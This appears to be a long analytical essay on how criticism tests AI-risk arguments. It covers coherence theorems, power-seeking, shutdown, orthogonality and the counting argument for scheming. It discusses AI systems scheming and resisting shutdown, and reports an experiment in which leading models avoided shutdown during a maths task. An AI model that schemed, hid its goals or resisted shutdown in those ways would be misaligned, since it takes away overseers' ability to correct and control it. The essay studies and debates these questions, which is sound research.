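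People rarely examine assumptions they don't know they are making. Someone who doesn't share an assumption is more likely to notice it, because they see what looks like a gap in the reasoning. Perry, for example, questioned what most physicists accepted about the Earth's interior, and Hermann questioned what most of them accepted about hidden variables.

Longino concluded that objectivity depends on how a whole community handles criticism. She set four conditions: the community must have public venues for criticism, its members must respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds, critics and authors must share some standards, and no view should prevail merely because of its holder's status. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she adjusted the last condition to allow for differences in expertise.

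AI risk forums meet some of these conditions well. Anyone can comment, and the *AI 2027* forecasters paid their critic titotal and revised their model. But open comments do not help test an assumption that all the commenters share. Longino therefore thought a community should also help dissenting views develop until they are strong enough to challenge it.

### A limit on what more critics can add

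Let b be the chance that a flaw, if there is one, lies in a blind spot that all the critics share. Let d be the chance that any one critic finds a flaw outside it. If n critics otherwise work independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is:

P(all miss) = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ

The table shows this chance when d is 0.3.

| Number of critics | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 percent | 73 percent | 79 percent |
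| 10 | 3 percent | 13 percent | 32 percent |
| 100 | Under 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |

The chance of missing the flaw never falls below b, so the likelihood ratio for survival cannot exceed 1/b, however many critics there are. If b is 0.3, the limit is about 3.3, and an argument that began with a 30 percent probability of being sound can reach at most 59 percent.

When the first ten critics find no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 30 to 57 percent. Ten more critics of the same kind would add less than two percentage points. But if the eleventh critic is an outsider with an independent 30 percent chance of finding any flaw, including one in the shared assumptions, and also finds none, the probability rises to 66 percent. Even an outsider with only a 10 percent chance would raise it to 60 percent by finding no flaw, which is higher than any number of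 insiders could raise it.

If the argument is flawed and ten insiders have missed the flaw, there is a 94 percent chance that it lies in their shared blind spot. A sponsor with money for one more review should spend it on someone with a different background. To estimate how likely a flaw is to fall in its blind spot, a group has to look at cases where someone eventually found something most of its members had missed, because members cannot report what they have overlooked.

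### The theorems behind the coherence argument

The coherence argument is a good case to examine because one of its premises is about published mathematics. The philosopher Elliott Thornley laid out the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, which he posted in 2023:

1. Theorems show that any agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
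2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying to swap fruit until you have your original piece back is dominated by keeping that piece and not paying. People who use the argument usually then say that expected-utility maximizers will probably want resources and resist being shut down.

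Thornley looked up the theorems that people cite for the first premise and concluded that none of them supports it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent acts as if maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It has nothing to do with dominated strategies |
| Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from different axioms | The same |
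| Dutch book arguments | People whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | The same, and it does not involve losses |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

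Completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley illustrates a third possibility with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if a dollar comes with the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap, and an agent with one cannot be an expected-utility maximizer.

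The usual argument against preferential gaps is that they cost money. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, since it has no preference between the two, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, so it has lost a dollar. But the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, in which case it would keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every trap of this kind without ever requiring it to act against its preferences.

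If he is right, some agents avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. That would be a counterexample to the first premise, and a sceptical reader can check it, as with Heawood's map.

### How defenders replied

Many readers objected to Thornley's title. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's theorem depends on assumptions. Arrow showed that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The same reader thought Thornley was attacking an extreme position that nobody held. Thornley had anticipated this complaint with an appendix of quotations from 14 works. He was happy for people to use the term "coherence theorem" differently, as long as they stopped claiming that a theorem supports the first premise.

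Yudkowsky, one of the argument's best-known users, offered to supply the missing theorem. He wrote that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him take its money. Thornley answered that his policy blocks such swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that behaves this way, and suggested that otherwise Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. He described an agent with a preferential gap only in the abstract, so Yudkowsky's request for a concrete example was still reasonable.

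Other readers argued that decision theory concerns only what an agent does. They said that an agent that remembers what it has turned down, and acts accordingly, will look more and more as if it had complete preferences. A reply in the same thread accepted this but pointed out that it might take a very long time.

The discussion also improved Thornley's essay. One reader noticed that his policy leads to bad choices when luck is involved. Someone who turned down a sure prize for a better gamble and lost would have to refuse a prize slightly smaller than the sure one. Thornley limited the policy to cases in which no new information has arrived. He also became less confident that advanced AI would know in advance what trades it will face. Without that knowledge, agents whose preferences are not transitive may lose money. His objection about completeness did not change.

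Some defenders fell back on the weaker claim that expected-utility maximizers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent possible will probably end up with something close to one. Thornley thought this could well be right. It is a reasonable conjecture, but it does not follow from a theorem.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) offers a theorem for a much more restricted setting, in which each action has a single certain result and the agent's values concern only the state of the world at a final moment. Some people who take AI risk seriously have stopped relying on the coherence argument. Tarsney assumes that AI agents will maximize expected utility because that is the standard assumption in the field, but says he is sceptical of the coherence argument for it and cites Thornley.

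### Whether it took an outsider

Thornley traced the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, so it had stood for about 16 years. But in 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had published a different objection in the essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives the highest value to its twitching in exactly that way. So even if advanced AI must maximize expected utility, it need not have dangerous goals.

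Shah, an insider, found a serious problem with the coherence arguments five years before Thornley. His objection is more damaging than Thornley's because it would apply even if the theorems proved everything their users thought they did. Grace (2021) argued against Shah's objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but in her later list of counterarguments she also doubted that the kind of goal-directedness that coherence arguments favour is dangerous.

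Yet Shah seems to have accepted the premise that Thornley attacked. Thornley's appendix includes Shah's essay, in which Shah wrote that an agent that departs from the theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". It also includes Grace's reply to Shah. On Thornley's reading, Shah and Grace both made the same mistake as the people who used the argument Shah criticized.

Shah disputed this in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, saying that nobody should expect a plain English description of a theorem to list every assumption, and that people had already discussed the problem with completeness in other words. Thornley agreed that readers could have worked out the error from Shah's earlier points and an essay by John Wentworth, but said he had not seen anyone state it. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about whether other writers had made a major error.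 Thornley has the better case on this, because a writer who had completeness in mind would have had little reason to cite Cox's theorem, which isn't about preferences.

The missing knowledge was available in a neighbouring field, economics. One reader cited a 1962 paper in which Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without the completeness axiom, 45 years before Omohundro's paper.

Thornley was only partly an outsider. He posts as EJT, worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute on the moral importance of future generations, and wrote the essay during a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety. He had much in common with the people he criticized, but his training had given him a reason to read the theorems closely. One case cannot determine the value of b, but this one suggests that a critic need not be hostile or distant to notice what a group has missed, and that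 a fellowship can be a cheap way to bring such critics in.

### Philosophers on the pursuit of power

Instrumental convergence has drawn more criticism from academic philosophers. Thorstad argues that its defenders have not established the strongest version, which the case for catastrophe depends on.

Defenders often support that version by saying that developers will accidentally give AI systems the wrong goals. Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. In experiments, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it began collecting keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that these mistakes come from simple systems or crudely specified goals. When he put Russell's example to the language model GPT-4o, it refused to infect anyone and gave the right moral reasons.

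The model's answer shows that it understands what people would object to, which Russell's imaginary system may not have. But this answer is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do, because an AI hiding its goals would answer the same way. Thorstad mentions this possibility but gives it little weight.

Other defenders have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The basic idea is that an agent with more options is more likely to be able to get what it wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each equally likely to be an agent's favourite. If the agent shuts down, it gets the first. If it keeps running, it can choose any of the other three, so it will prefer to keep running three times out of four. The best-known theorem of this kind, from 2021, covers much more complicated situations, but Thorstad concludes that it does not establish a drive strong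 enough to cause a catastrophe.

In the four-outcome example, the agent avoids shutdown, but nothing suggests that the agent would harm anyone to do so. Like the counting argument for scheming, the example also treats the agent's goals as random, although developers try hard to choose them.

Tarsney finds the existing theorems too narrow because they assume particular kinds of goals and surroundings. He reports that another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, accepts that some goals are instrumentally convergent but does not count power among them. Tarsney thinks the original idea contains "at least an element of truth" and sets out to prove a more general version.

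Tarsney assumes we know nothing about an agent's ultimate goals, only that it will choose the best means to them. Every outcome is then as likely as any other to be the one the agent values most. Under these assumptions, he shows that power is a convergent instrumental goal on several definitions of power. But he also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Suppose one option guarantees a choice between two outcomes, while another gives a 50% chance of choosing among ten and otherwise no choice. An agent with one strong favourite among many outcomes may prefer the gamble, while an agent that only wants to avoid a few terrible outcomes may prefer the guarantee. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power, so we can't predict what it will do.

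The prediction improves as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position whatever it wanted. Tarsney's result is therefore most useful for the systems that worry people most. However, he does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train away the tendency to seek power.

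The claim that power is useful for many goals has survived the philosophers' criticism and now has a more general proof. The claim that AI agents would seize enough power to cause a catastrophe has not been refuted, but there are well-argued objections to the leading arguments for it.

### Shutting down a dangerous system

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related argument about self-preservation. Agents can have several goals at once, and a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. An AI that cares even partly about human welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown if its actions were about to destroy humanity. To show that it would resist anyway, defenders have to assume that it cares little about people or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

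Thorstad also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 leading AI models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told these models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions about how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested.

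Thorstad is right that this experiment is far from evidence that models would resist in a catastrophe. The models were trying to finish a harmless task, and most of them complied. But the experiment also does not support the conclusion that models would not resist in a catastrophe. Clear instructions worked on models that had little to lose by obeying, and nobody has tested a system that could cause a catastrophe and would benefit from one.

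In the most careful theorem on the other side, Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog wants one thing if nobody objects and another once someone has asked it to stop, and an AI might have the same kind of preference.

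Thornley undermined one argument for AI risk and then strengthened another, which counts against treating critics and defenders as fixed camps. Thorstad's two papers would probably share any blind spot, so they are not evidence from two independent critics. Thorstad and Tarsney had both reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, so they already knew the field well when they published these criticisms.

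### Two kinds of intelligence

A more distant pair of critics charged the standard argument with using its central word in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

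Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A program with superhuman skill at chess is harmless as long as it considers nothing but the board. To get out of control, it would have to think about its electricity supply, its opponents and the rest of the world, which takes general intelligence. But the claim that intelligence can go with any goal makes most sense for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the best means to a given goal. A system with general intelligence should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, as people do.

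Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect the program to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had defended the standard argument in earlier work, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that the program could consider this thought but says it would reject it as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, because it values only winning at Go. Similarly, he argues, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips, and would usually keep its current goal. He allows for exceptions,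 such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the weaker one changes its goal.

Häggström has shown that being able to reflect on a goal doesn't imply giving it up. Müller and Cannon need a further premise to get from one to the other, and they do not establish it. But Häggström concedes that if there are objective moral truths, an AI might discover them and change its goals as a result. The dispute therefore uncovered an assumption about ethics that is missing from the short version of the argument. Longino thought a community needs criticism that uncovers such assumptions.

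Cannon also asked readers of the forum LessWrong to find mistakes in the paper, in a post titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One reader rejected the idea that rational agents would naturally discover what is good and want to do it. Another believed in objective moral truths but still thought AI was dangerous, because an AI might know that making paperclips is wrong and make them anyway. This reply is stronger than Häggström's in one respect, because it works whether or not such truths exist.

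A third reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a mathematically defined agent that is superintelligent in theory and whose goals do not change. Someone else objected that AIXI-tl cannot reason about its goals, so it cannot show what happens to agents that do.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related charge. It accuses some people who worry about AI of confusing the claim that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal with the claim that it is likely to have a harmful one. This criticism does not depend on any view about ethics or the nature of intelligence. It is also easier to check, because a reader only has to see whether an author gives a separate reason for thinking a harmful goal is likely.

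### What outsiders get wrong

The first reader to answer Cannon made a more basic complaint. Müller and Cannon had written that superintelligent AI "would be" out of human control. The reader said that few people who worry about AI believe this, and that most think only that it could be, or that the chance is unacceptably high. One of the authors confirmed that "would be" meant "definitely would be" and accepted that the argument might not need such a strong premise.

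This problem is common in outside criticism, because people who haven't spent years in a field often have to reconstruct its arguments from a few famous texts and may refute a version that hardly anyone holds. It is also hard to prevent, because insiders do not always agree on what their own argument is. Müller and Cannon had shown drafts to Häggström and to Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, and Häggström thought their reconstruction captured an important part of how many researchers think.

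Authors can be wrong when they say that nobody holds the version a critic attacks. Readers said this to Thornley, who could point to the 14 works he had quoted. An author who makes this complaint should name the version that people do hold, so that the critic can examine it.

Misreadings make an outsider's objections and silence less informative. Suppose an outside critic reports a serious flaw in 50 percent of flawed arguments and, through misreading, in 40 percent of sound ones. If an argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound, a report of a flaw raises the probability that it is flawed only from 70 to 74 percent. If the critic reports no serious flaw, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 30 to 34 percent.

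Now suppose the author first confirms that the critic has stated the argument correctly, and that this reduces false alarms to 10 percent. The argument would then be 92 percent likely to be flawed if the critic reported a flaw, and 44 percent likely to be sound if the critic found none. Checking a one-page summary might take the author an hour, and it would make either verdict much more useful.

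## The attack on the counting argument

In February 2024, two machine learning researchers attacked a central argument for expecting AI systems to scheme. The argument's defenders replied within days, and several people later recorded whether the exchange had changed their minds.

### The strict version and the hazy one

Suppose a developer rewards an AI model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith lists four kinds of model that would do well in training. One wants gold coins, a second wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins, and a third wants the reward itself. The fourth, a schemer, wants something else and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

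Only a schemer could have almost any goal, provided that the goal extends beyond the current round of training and scheming is a good way to achieve it. In that sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.

The strict version of the argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. This follows if training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring models, but Carlsmith saw no clear reason to assume that. A man who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith also pointed out that counting doesn't account for how powerfully training selects. Even if schemers' goals outnumbered all others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, 100 training steps that each halved the remaining possibilities would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million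 steps.

The hazy version claims only that, because many different goals would lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. The number of goals still matters a little. For example, Carlsmith doesn't take seriously the possibility that a model does well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since so few goals would lead to it.

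Carlsmith called the hazy version "unprincipled and informal" but said it was the one that moved him. He did not give either version a separate probability. He also suspected that scheming seemed plausible to him partly because the people around him took it seriously. If so, his acceptance is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks, because it partly comes from theirs.

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about a 25 percent chance that a model would do well in training largely as a way to gain power. He assumed that developers would use standard methods to train a model that was somewhat better than humans, pursued its goals coherently and understood that it was in training. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, he said the number came from his gut. He also wrote that most of the other arguments for scheming rely on some form of counting. For example, people who expect training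 to produce a dangerous long-term goal by chance usually expect it because there are so many such goals. Refuting the counting argument would therefore damage much of the case for scheming.

### How long people had used it

The argument was about four years old by then. Mark Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, gave it under the name "counting argument" and credited earlier versions to a paper called *Risks from Learned Optimization*. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which improves a network through many small adjustments.)

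Xu borrowed an illustration from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God wants people to obey him. Jesus obeys because he wants what God wants, Martin Luther because he studies the Bible to find out what God wants, and Blaise Pascal because he hopes to go to heaven. There is only one Jesus and few Luthers, but anyone who shares Pascal's beliefs about heaven could be a Pascal, whatever they hope to find there. Xu inferred that a model chosen at random from those that did well in training would probably be deceptive, and that anyone who expected otherwise had to show that training favours honest models.

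Evan Hubinger (2022) used the same illustration in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk he gave at several places, including Anthropic. He argued that this kind of deception was the default outcome of machine learning.

Xu listed reasons the argument might be wrong, such as the possibility that a model would care only about its current round of training. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argued that a model early in training should expect much more training under close supervision, so it would have a reason to scheme only if it cared more about what it could achieve after that training than about what it could achieve before. Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking, challenged the counting itself with the example that people build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car.

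Carlsmith thought in 2024 that arguments about scheming had received "way too little direct attention" for something so central to the debate. If he was right, few people had tried to refute the counting argument, so its survival until then was weak evidence that it was sound.

### A parallel argument with a false conclusion

Quintin Pope, who had criticized Yudkowsky's podcast interview a year earlier, wrote the attack with Nora Belrose. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) begins with a parody about overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. In the parody, a network has to follow a fairly specific rule to do well on new examples, while a network that overfits can do almost anything with them. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so training should produce one.

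Belrose and Pope applied this reasoning to a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. The network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. For each of the others, it could give any of 19,999 answers. The number of rules that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those rules that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained this way learn to solve addition problems they have not seen.

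Networks can follow the bad rules, though a defender might suspect otherwise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, and their settings were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can follow more rules, but they usually generalize better.

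The attack refutes one inference, that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. It leaves open whether training produces schemers for some other reason.

Belrose and Pope blamed the failure on the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. They mentioned a well-known paradox about a factory that makes cubes with sides up to one metre long. The problem is to find the probability that the next cube's sides will be no longer than half a metre. If every length is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if every area up to one square metre is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. The principle provides no basis for choosing among these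 answers.

The same thing happens with Carlsmith's four kinds of model. Someone who is indifferent between the kinds should give scheming a 25 percent chance, while someone who is indifferent between individual goals should consider it almost certain. (Carlsmith did not reach his own 25 percent in this way.)

One way to rescue the principle is to apply it only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI stored its goal in one place and the rest of the system worked towards whatever goal was stored there, the goal would explain the AI's behaviour. It might then be reasonable to be indifferent between goals but not between behaviours, and the parody would fail.

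Belrose and Pope doubt that AI systems will have a separate place for goals. In their view, a network learns many habits that suit different situations, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of its behaviour. They argue that a separate place for goals would waste capacity, because the network would have to keep knowledge useful only for goals it did not have.

They add that even a system with an explicit internal target need not pursue it cunningly. For example, a hospital's software might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that looks least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it compares enough plans, it will probably choose an absurd one, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. It is much less likely to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because it learned to predict lawsuits from the records of ordinary operations.

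This part of the attack is less convincing. Carlsmith answered that people really do book flights to New York because they want to go to New York, and a capable AI might have goals in the same sense. But Belrose explained in the comments that the discussion of goals was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of the principle of indifference; readers who reject the principle altogether do not need it.

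Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody only removes a reason to expect scheming, which is not enough to support that estimate, so they also offered reasons to think that training disfavours scheming. For example, a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape, while networks tend to learn rules whose output changes only slightly when the input does. They covered these reasons only briefly and promised a longer discussion.

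### Turner's memo

Alex Turner read a draft of the essay and wrote a memo for a retreat, which he published in March 2024 as *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. His diagnosis is more precise: he argues that the counting argument relies on counting the wrong things, which doesn't depend on rejecting the principle of indifference.

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose 1,000 bad rules each correspond to one setting, and one good rule corresponds to a million. Someone who counts rules will expect a bad one, even though a setting picked at random will produce the good one 99.9 percent of the time. A better counting argument would have to estimate what share of the possible settings lead to scheming. Turner says nobody understands networks well enough to do that.

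He also limited his objection to the claim that a model would become a schemer even if its developers only trained it to predict text and then adjusted it lightly with human feedback. He did not discuss models that developers deliberately train to act on their own, and he still worried about people turning AI into agents and giving them large projects. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks, so this limit matters more than it did in 2024.

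Turner thought the mistake had bad practical consequences, because some proposals for regulation are based on the fear of accidental schemers. He wrote that without the counting argument, the probability of scheming falls substantially and researchers can rely more on experiments. But he said that his criticism did not prove scheming impossible.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith welcomed the essay and said that if all the arguments for scheming proved worthless, he would have to lower his overall estimate of the danger. He then defended the hazy version of the counting argument.

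Carlsmith gave the example of Bob, whose city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, most people would think it quite likely that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant on Saturday. They then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. They would have guessed wrong about his leisure by counting venues, but Carlsmith doubted that this should change their minds about his dinner. Similarly, it may have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had checked, and finding otherwise need not affect what people think about scheming.

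Carlsmith would accept a different argument, that whatever keeps training from overfitting also keeps it from producing schemers, but someone would have to say what that is. A tendency to behave consistently would not rule out schemers, because a schemer consistently pursues its own goal both in training and afterwards. A preference for simple rules might explain why networks generalize, but a schemer's goal could also be very simple.

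He also objected to rejecting the principle of indifference altogether. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and there is no other evidence, it would be odd to suspect one resident, Mortimer Snodgrass, more than any other. Critics of the principle need to explain why it is sensible to spread suspicion evenly across the residents but not to spread probability evenly across an AI's possible goals.

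How much the overfitting result should lower the estimated chance of scheming depends on how closely overfitting and scheming are related. If they are unrelated, the estimate should stay the same. Suppose instead that both depend on whether training follows the count, and someone thinks there is an even chance that it does. They put the chance of scheming at 90 percent if it does and 10 percent if it doesn't, or 50 percent overall. They also think networks would have a 5 percent chance of generalizing well if training followed the count and an 80 percent chance otherwise. Learning that networks do generalize well then lowers their estimate of the chance of scheming to about 15 percent.

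Both figures are far from 0.1 percent, and the lower one is probably closer to the truth, because both questions concern what a network learns from examples that fit many different rules.

### Hubinger's count of programs

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake, because a proper count does not predict overfitting. He imagined fitting a rule to data points that lie on a line. Many programs produce the line, since anyone can take the shortest one and add comments that have no effect. It is therefore wrong to count only one way to learn the line against the huge number of ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

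Suppose every program is 100 bits long, where each bit is a 0 or a 1. If the line takes 20 bits to specify, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs produce it. If memorizing the points takes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ programs do that, which is about a trillion times fewer. Counting every program equally therefore gives simple rules more weight, and it correctly predicts that networks generalize.

Hubinger thinks a count of this kind can still favour schemers. Whether it does depends on how many bits it takes to specify the right goal and how many extra bits the machinery for scheming takes, and nobody knows either number. Suppose that specifying exactly the right goal takes 30 bits, and that in a schemer those 30 bits can be anything. If the machinery for scheming took no extra bits, schemers would outnumber honest models by about a billion to one. If it took 40 extra bits, honest models would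 outnumber schemers by about 1,000 to one.

Steven Byrnes later argued that the machinery needed for scheming should not count against it, because people who ask whether a powerful AI will scheme are already assuming that it can plan and deceive. He accepted that deception takes extra computing time, which is some evidence against scheming, but thought it might be a tiny amount. Carlsmith puts much more weight on the extra reasoning and considers it an important reason for hope.

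Belrose and Pope's side replied that a theory about abstract computer programs may not apply to neural networks. They also denied having invented the crude version of the argument. Hubinger's talk introduced the comparison by asking "how many models are in each model class?" Hubinger could point out that he presented the count as a first approximation to simplicity. Both readings of the talk are reasonable, but people who heard only the short version would have learned an argument that doesn't work.

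### Did people have to prevent overfitting?

In an October 2024 comment, Ebenezer Dukakis accepted the parody but drew a different lesson from it. Dukakis wrote that systems such as ChatGPT generalize because of many years of research on techniques for discouraging overfitting, known as regularization, a term the essay never uses. If early networks did overfit by default, the first networks capable of scheming might scheme by default until researchers learned to prevent it.

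Belrose and Pope had written that deep learning must be strongly biased toward generalizing the way people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. Another commenter answered that developers notice when a system learns the wrong thing and then collect more varied data. This happened in an experiment with a simple video game. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin in a few percent of the training games, the AI learned to go to the coin.

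Both sides can use this experiment. The AI first learned the wrong goal, but a small change to the games fixed it, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new games. Byrnes replied that a game-playing AI of that kind was far too simple to scheme. A schemer with any goal would also have collected the coin wherever the researchers put it.

The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness that supports those who worry about scheming. Researchers could learn to prevent overfitting because they can easily detect it by testing the network on examples it has not seen. But a schemer would try to pass any test it recognized. Even if scheming is no harder to prevent than overfitting, researchers will find it harder to tell whether they have prevented it.

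### What each side conceded

According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that counting functions (the rules a network might follow) is not a valid way to argue. Hubinger also accepted that some people would make the simpler argument Belrose and Pope attacked, and that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception was likely. Carlsmith had already declined to rely on the strict version. Nobody prominent in the exchange defended the counting argument in the form that the parody attacks.

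Barnett, who later called the case for doom unfalsifiable, agreed that the strict version of the counting argument was very weak and that the hazy version was weak. But he thought "no evidence" was too strong and the 0.1 percent estimate was far too confident. He thought the argument that developers might accidentally reward models for scheming was more plausible. Belrose replied that "no evidence" was fine when the amount was negligible. She added that she and Pope had not meant to deny that it can be useful to describe some AI systems as having goals.

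### Who changed their mind

The clearest statement comes from Will Howard, who highlighted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2024 and called reading it "a turning point". He had taken counting arguments seriously before, but now largely rejected them unless there was a strong reason to think the principle of indifference applied.

Turner had changed his mind too, though he does not credit the essay. He had written two papers proving that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to seek power, and by 2024 he was calling himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments". He said he had spent thousands of hours on such theorems because of a confused idea about reward.

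One later reviewer on LessWrong disliked much of the essay's philosophy but thought its central point important enough for a score of +9. After reading Byrnes's comment that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, the reviewer lowered the score to +1. Another reviewer found the essay helpful for thinking about scheming, but found the discussion it provoked more helpful.

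Hubinger did not change his view. Carlsmith said that some points close to the essay's had shifted his, but he did not give a new estimate. Another defender, arguing with the first reviewer, maintained that most goals are misaligned on every reasonable measure he could define. There is good evidence that the attack changed some minds, but not that it changed the opinion of the field, because nobody seems to have surveyed the essay's readers and commenters are not a representative sample.

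People now present the case somewhat differently. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* (2024), a believer argues from how deception might come about. The believer notes that job seekers and politicians often hide their motives when others are selecting among them, and claims that the same could happen in current language models in at least three ways. The sceptic answers that the comparison works only if similar causes operate in people and models. The believer's argument would be easier to investigate than a count of possible goals.

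But the older form is still in use. On the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an AI would pursue anything other than what it was trained to pursue, and answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, takes such statements as proof that counting has always been the core of MIRI's position. Gyges compares the counting argument to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance, which ignores that natural selection keeps the improvements.

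The comparison is a fair criticism of the quoted sentence, because developers do not choose an AI at random, just as evolution does not select proteins at random. But Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to how evolution gave humans unexpected desires, and the objection to counting does not address that argument. In May 2026 people on LessWrong were still debating how much one can infer from counting possible minds.

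### How far the critics were outsiders

Belrose, Pope and Turner were only partly outsiders. Pope and Turner worked on AI alignment, all three published where their opponents would read them, and Carlsmith had commented on a draft of the essay. The three critics differed from their opponents mainly in which evidence they considered relevant. They started from how ordinary neural networks behave, whereas Hubinger reasoned partly from an idealized theory of programs.

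That difference seems to have been enough to reveal the problem, just as Thornley's training in philosophy was enough to reveal the problem with the coherence theorems. Belrose and Pope relied on something machine learning researchers already knew, that large networks generalize. But Carlsmith, an insider, had also noticed part of the problem and published his doubts about the strict version three months before the attack, so any blind spot insiders shared did not extend to all of them.

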